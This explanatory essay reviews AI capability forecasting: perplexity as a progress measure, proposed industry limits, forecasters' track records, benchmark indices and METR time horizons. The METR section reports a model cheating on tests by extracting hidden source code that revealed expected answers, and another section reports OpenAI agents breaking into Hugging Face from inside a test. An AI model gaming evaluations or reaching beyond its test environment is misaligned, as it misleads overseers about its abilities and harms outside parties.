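If every existing model scores at chance on a task, their scores show no trend to extrapolate. Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine found a partial solution in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). A model that fails a task when given a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on thousands of them. Fine-tuning on more examples allows even weaker models to succeed.

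Suppose models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples gain an ability once their pretraining loss falls to 2.4. With 1,000 examples, the loss must fall to 2.3, and with 100, to 2.2. If this pattern continues, a prompt with ten examples should start to work at a loss of 2.1. The team fitted a more elaborate formula based on the same idea.

They checked it on four tests, including MMLU and school mathematics problems, for which they already knew when the ability appeared. In some cases, they could use small models to predict correctly whether a model with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. At recent rates, that is about a year's growth in training compute. The method needs a test and training examples, so it can only be used to predict abilities that somebody has already thought of.

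### Perplexity and Intelligence

Developers usually keep their loss curves secret. But on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the log-perplexity (loss per token) of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5. The models were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code that they had not trained on.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki connects with it |
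|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Major advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | A run of original results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring them out. If so, the pretrained model's loss is a better guide to progress than any benchmark. Loss can also be measured on the same text for years, whereas benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had become too easy by the time of GPT-4.

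He says it was "not at all clear a priori" that the abilities would appear at these values. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. It is hard to see how this forecast could fail, since a much better model will nearly always do something new. A stronger test would be to name an ability and the loss at which it should appear before training the model.

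Pachocki's main example of sudden change is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year. When it switched to the model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks deep learning research could change just as fast, because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. He warns of a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

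The footnotes qualify the figures. In one, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI says its loss began to fall much faster in 2026. It attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki chose internal code because OpenAI relies on those numbers most, but he accepts that code is a poor guide to the general ability of models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

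### Three years of progress with almost the same loss

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the measure is useful but points to a long flat stretch in OpenAI's graph. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, and the two had nearly the same loss. He attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to post-training and the move to reasoning models. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and has since fallen a long way.

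GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, but someone who had watched only the loss would have expected them to be about equal. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses gains of this kind, including those from chain-of-thought reasoning. Loss doesn't predict when developers will learn to bring out a model's abilities, even if GPT-4 already had these in some latent form, as he could reply. Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable gives that reply some support.

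Mowshowitz also asks how much of the link between loss and ability is causal. Models, data, training methods and harnesses were all improving at once, so almost any measure of progress would have been at a new best when the mathematical results appeared.

### Problems with the measurement

Per-token loss depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a 400-byte piece of code is 91 with either of two tokenizers. If one cuts the code into 100 tokens and the other into 110, the loss per token is 0.91 with the first and 0.83 with the second. That difference is more than half the gap between GPT-4 and the mathematics model, even though the model predicts the code equally well in both cases.

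*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects the published perplexities of several model families for this effect, by amounts ranging from nothing to more than 20%. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not account for the change. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it should tend to produce fewer, longer tokens, with a higher loss on each. Without a correction, the flat stretch after GPT-4 would hide some real improvement.

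The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the whole shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it possible, and OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. Random error is probably a smaller danger than similarity between the test code and the training data. If the losses on single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, the average over 100,000 tokens has a standard error of only about 0.006. But if newer models had trained on public code that happens to resemble OpenAI's, their scores would improve more than their general ability.

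A score on code may also be a poor guide to other subjects. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *PALOMA*, a test made up of many separate kinds of text, to avoid assuming that a model's perplexity on one carries over to the rest. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the relation between a model's losses on different datasets depended mainly on the pretraining data and the tokenizer, and much less on the model's size or architecture. Models from two laboratories with different pretraining data could therefore have the same loss on OpenAI's code but quite different losses on chemistry.

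Nobody knows the irreducible loss of the sample either. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that progress will seem to slow near this floor, while small gains will mean larger leaps in ability. Suppose the scaling exponent is 0.1 and the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.50, the reducible loss falls from 0.41 to 0.26, which takes about 95 times as much compute. If the floor is 0.65, it falls from 0.26 to 0.11, which takes about 5,400 times as much compute.

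### Microsoft's figure and other replies

Microsoft was the first other company to respond with its own score. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported that the company's new pretrained model, MAI-Base-2, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use the test, so the two scores are directly comparable. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). In October it was still in post-training.

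This could become a useful test of Pachocki's theory. If pretraining loss largely determines what a model can do, MAI-Base-2 should be about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol after similar post-training. A large difference would suggest that the data or the post-training matters more than he thinks, though outsiders would have trouble telling which.

Other laboratories would need a different unit. Suleyman suggested bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. In the example above, it is 91/(400 × ln 2), or 0.33, with either tokenizer. He also said that the industry would need new test sets, since few companies can expect access to OpenAI's code.

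Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the figures and asked other companies to publish theirs. Her colleague, who posts as Tenobrus, was unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Google DeepMind researchers were less enthusiastic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports their objection that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its own curve, but expects it to wait until at least December 14, when legal restrictions following its stock market listing end.

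### Testing as training goes on

A developer that can't predict an ability can still test for it repeatedly. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute counts efficiency gains as well as extra FLOP. The policy also called for tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

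Testing at each fourfold increase in effective compute can leave long gaps between tests. Suppose a new model will use 16 times the effective compute of the last model the developer tested. The first test comes at 4 times, a quarter of the way through the training run, and the second comes at the end. If the run lasts less than three months, an ability that appears just after the first test could go unnoticed for the rest of the run.

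Tests on a half-trained model also tend to underestimate its abilities, because its learning rate hasn't come down yet and it has had no post-training. A developer can partly correct for this by quickly finishing a copy's training and testing the copy, but the full post-training may still bring out abilities that the quick version did not.

Testing can continue after training, while the developer decides whether to release the model. Exame (2026) mentions that in September OpenAI dropped the release of a successor to GPT-6 Astra because, according to the Wall Street Journal, the model had done worse in safety tests. Withholding a model does not protect the public from what it does during testing. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test.

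### A common limit

In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Pachocki calls for a standard under which no developer would pass a set level of capability, based on "perplexity and other measurements", until they can monitor AI systems better. The standard would include concrete requirements for going beyond this first limit, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Further limits would follow.

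An agreement of this kind requires only a measure that tracks abilities in general, so nobody has to know which ability comes next. But Pachocki has proposed no number or date, and Exame points out that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he has in mind. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't specify what the safety milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

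The choice of unit would matter more under a limit on loss than it does now, because companies would have a reason to make their loss look high. If the limit applied to loss per token, they could do this by using a tokenizer with longer tokens, without making the model any weaker. Measuring loss in bits per byte would close this loophole. A limit on pretraining loss alone would leave a bigger one, because a company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and keep improving the model with post-training. OpenAI's models improved enormously through post-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and a limit set just below GPT-4's loss might not have prevented any of that improvement.

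## How well people have forecast AI progress

Most people who forecast AI rely on published results, past trends and their own judgment, and have no series of trial models to extrapolate from. Since 2021 several groups have collected numerical forecasts for specific dates, and many of those dates have now passed.

### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four Junes. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probabilities for a range of scores and competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each benchmark. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared their first-year forecasts with the results.

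| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU exam questions | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2, short videos of actions | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 photographs altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, so the forecasters expected a gain of about six points, but the actual gain was 43. They had not expected scores above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The altered photographs are an early, well-documented case of a smaller error in the opposite direction, since forecasters expected vision systems to become harder to fool more quickly than they did.

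Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, but that doesn't explain the MATH result. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, published his own prediction, and the result fell even further outside his range than outside Hypermind's. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

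Minerva, a Google model, set the record on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate. Google had trained Minerva further on mathematical text and had it write out its reasoning. The only MATH results available to forecasters in 2021 were apparently from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without written reasoning, so their trend didn't include the technique that was about to matter most.

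Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second year and did well. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MMLU again. Steinhardt had written down which improvements he expected, and most of them happened, although he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. Unlike the forecasters of 2021, he had already seen what Minerva's methods could do.

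### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts in the subjects of the questions and superforecasters, people with proven records of forecasting all kinds of events. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

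The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to this result and three others.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

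The four mistakes are related, so together they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. Better language models raised the scores on all four tests, so anyone who underestimated those models would probably have been wrong on all four.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was, and far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither did better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

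### Fourteen per cent, then 33

In November and December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

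GPT-5.2's score comes from solving five of 15 problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five of 15 about one time in 20, and testing several companies' models made it more likely that one would do so by luck. According to a note to the survey, four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. The forecast was probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

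### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Experts and superforecasters may be too cautious about AI. The AI Digest surveyed 421 people from a group with a reputation for being too bold. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

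| Question | Value at the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
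| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and the others were either too high or too low. On Cybench, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the starting figure was out of date. Many expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion.

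The SWE-bench miss may reflect flaws in the benchmark more than the models' abilities. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty questions were holding scores down, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them pass tests that reject correct answers.

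### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Some of its authors expected slower progress, including Lifland, whose median for the coding milestone was 2030.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. Progress was slowest on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, which was about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

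*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The increase from February's 65% doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because the new estimate left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench. The result also depends on the method of averaging. The February figure was an average across categories, while a simple average of the individual predictions already gave 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute and would have dominated a simple average.

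These differences shift the dates considerably. Kokotajlo estimates that fully automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. As of late November, a list of posts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, included no newer grading.

### Dates that move

Metaculus asks forecasters when a "weakly general" AI will arrive. To qualify, a single system has to pass a conversation test with human judges, do well on tests of language and school mathematics, and learn to play an old Atari game. The crowd's forecast moved later between 2025 and 2026, and by late July 2026 it was August 2028.

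Forecasters now expect a later date, but the question is still open, so their earlier forecasts have not yet been proven wrong. Part of the delay would occur even if nobody learned anything new. If an event has the same chance of happening every day, its median date moves one day later for each day that passes without it. The question also stays open until somebody runs these particular tests on a single system, however good AI becomes at other things.

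Forecasts of "general AI" can differ by decades because forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a strict definition, under which AI must beat most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert in its panel expected this by 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. Past accuracy is little help in choosing between such long-range forecasts, because in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they expected.

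A count of correct forecasts also means little without the probabilities assigned to them. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That would be a poor record for predictions considered nearly certain and a very good one for long shots.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Since individual forecasters rarely beat a simple trend, the choice of trend matters a great deal. Single benchmarks are a poor choice, because models soon reach the top score. Epoch AI combines many of them into one index, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The model's expected score is

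1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A program chooses the values for each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness that best fit all the known scores. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, one with 150 should score 73%, and one with 170 should score 95%. A benchmark with the same steepness but a difficulty of 160 separates the last two models better, at 27% and 73%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests, for example by having taken both.

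The index has followed straight lines quite closely, but the slope increased in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier rate of eight. Its later estimate, based on data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The first models trained to reason at length also came out in 2024.

A forecast that extended the old trend from April 2024 would have predicted a rise of about 13 points by December 2025. At the new rate, the rise was 25. The forecast would have been right that progress would continue, but nearly ten months behind by the end. Epoch AI identified the change afterwards, using data that no forecaster had in 2024.

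Extrapolating a trend in the wrong quantity can cause larger errors. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. The writer Scott Alexander, in a retrospective quoted in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post, puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the second a 243-fold gain. Cotra's estimate came mainly from measurements of how little compute researchers needed to match AlexNet, which by then was an easy target, and progress was much faster on harder tasks.

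### METR's time horizon

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how steeply success falls with length. The horizon, h, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The figure has nothing to do with how long the model itself works.

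*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three months since 2024. Other estimates for the recent period are closer to four months. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used, because a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every three months grows 16-fold.

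People underestimated this trend too. In mid-January 2026 Cotra, who had placed third among the 421 forecasters, predicted the year-end horizon. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her forecast looked clearly too low.

By then, however, the measurements had become very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from five to 66 hours. If GPT-5's horizon was three hours, the low end implies a doubling every eight months since GPT-5's release, and the high end implies one every six weeks. The interval was so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so one or two lucky results can change the estimate enormously. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon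 of at least 16 hours.

In June METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated this cheating. The gap between those figures is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR doesn't regard either figure as a reliable measure of what the model can do.

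METR has since changed its tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on only five difficult tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Its November 20 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

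*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports continued exponential progress in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so progress on such tasks may be a poor guide to progress on others.

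### The cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute tracks a similar horizon for computer security tasks. In late 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2026 it shortened that estimate, and new models, including Mythos Preview, then exceeded the revised trend as well.

Two revisions in the same direction suggest that the early estimate understated the rate of progress or that progress had sped up. A few models above the trend line aren't enough to tell which, or whether the faster rate will last. An unusually strong model could be the start of a steeper trend or a single jump after which the old rate resumes. Forecasters have to wait for several more models to find out, and by then a warning would be much less useful.

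### How often trends break

AI Impacts' study of technology found ten breaks that each equaled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. The researchers went looking for breaks, so such breaks are probably rarer in technologies chosen at random.

Even if each trend rarely breaks, a break in at least one of many trends can be quite likely. Suppose any one metric has a 1% chance of a large break in a decade. With 50 independent metrics, there is a 39% chance that at least one will break in that time. AI has hundreds of benchmarks, so a jump on one of them is weak evidence that progress as a whole has left its trend. AI benchmarks are also much younger than most of the trends in the study, and many have too short a history to establish how much progress to expect in a century,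 or even a decade.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that extending the current trend is the best forecast even if today's methods eventually stop working. It uses Lindy's law to estimate when a new method will arrive. The law assumes that something *a* years old has a probability of *t*/(*a* + *t*) of ending within the next *t* years. The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important invention would be 25% within three years and 50% within nine. Laboratories could then apply it immediately with the computers they already have.

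This rule is very rough because it uses a single past interval and depends on which inventions count as equally important. Still, the argument shows that needing a new idea isn't a good reason to expect a long delay. It gives less reason to expect the new method to continue progress at the old rate, and the change in the Epoch index shows that the rate can change even when progress continues.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

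In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent researchers on AI risk, argued about what people can predict from smooth trends. Christiano expected fairly gradual progress on the things people care about, and he offered to make predictions about benchmarks, revenue or the jobs that AI does. Yudkowsky accepted that some trend lines stay straight, but thought they left out the important events. He compared them to a smooth trend in human brain size over a million years, which no one could use to predict when people would land on the moon.

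Much of the argument was about GPT-3. On a standard test of predicting text, it was only one or two years ahead of the earlier trend, so in one sense it was not very surprising. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that nobody had predicted from the trend in prediction error that a model of that size would learn from examples in its prompt, and that nobody could use the trend to work out which error rate would allow a model to break into computers. Yudkowsky added that the trend would be informative to someone who had watched other planets develop AI and knew where on it each ability appeared.

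Christiano was willing to use measures other than money and benchmarks, but was sceptical if the other side could not propose any. Another participant went further and asked them to name a specific jump in advance and define it clearly enough to bet on. Otherwise, people can call any impressive result a jump after it happens. This is a fair challenge, because people who never assign probabilities can't be shown to be wrong. But Yudkowsky's point was that nobody could predict the jumps, and failing to predict them would not make them gradual.

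Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which to compare their views. In early 2022 both thought an AI was unlikely to reach olympiad gold by 2025, but Christiano gave it a probability below 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. An AI reached gold in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of at least two. Someone who had thought their views equally credible should now give Yudkowsky's about two chances in three on this evidence alone, which is a modest shift.

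The other forecasts partly support both sides. The 421 respondents predicted several benchmark scores closely a year ahead, which is the kind of foresight Christiano claimed. But those benchmarks already existed, and their creators had already chosen which abilities to measure. Similarly, a forecaster can extend the index by 15 points and calculate the expected score on any test of known difficulty, but not on a test that nobody has written. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist could not say which abilities would come next, even with access to the company's private loss curves.

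Smooth curves can be useful even when they don't predict specific capabilities. In the early decades of the computer industry, people could infer from the steady fall in transistor prices that computers would keep getting cheaper and that people would find major new uses for them, but not that smartphones were coming. A government or company can use such a curve to prepare for rapid change, though it can't tell from the curve which safeguard it will need first.

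To forecast a particular event, forecasters have to guess where on the curve it lies. Lifland and colleagues have tried to do this for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code. They used to work from METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, because the required uplift is easier to estimate.

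Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The present uplift is uncertain, though. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, while a METR study found as little as 1.04, which METR considers too low. With the same doubling time and target, the automated coder would arrive after 13 months if uplift is now 4, and after 44 months if it is 1.04.
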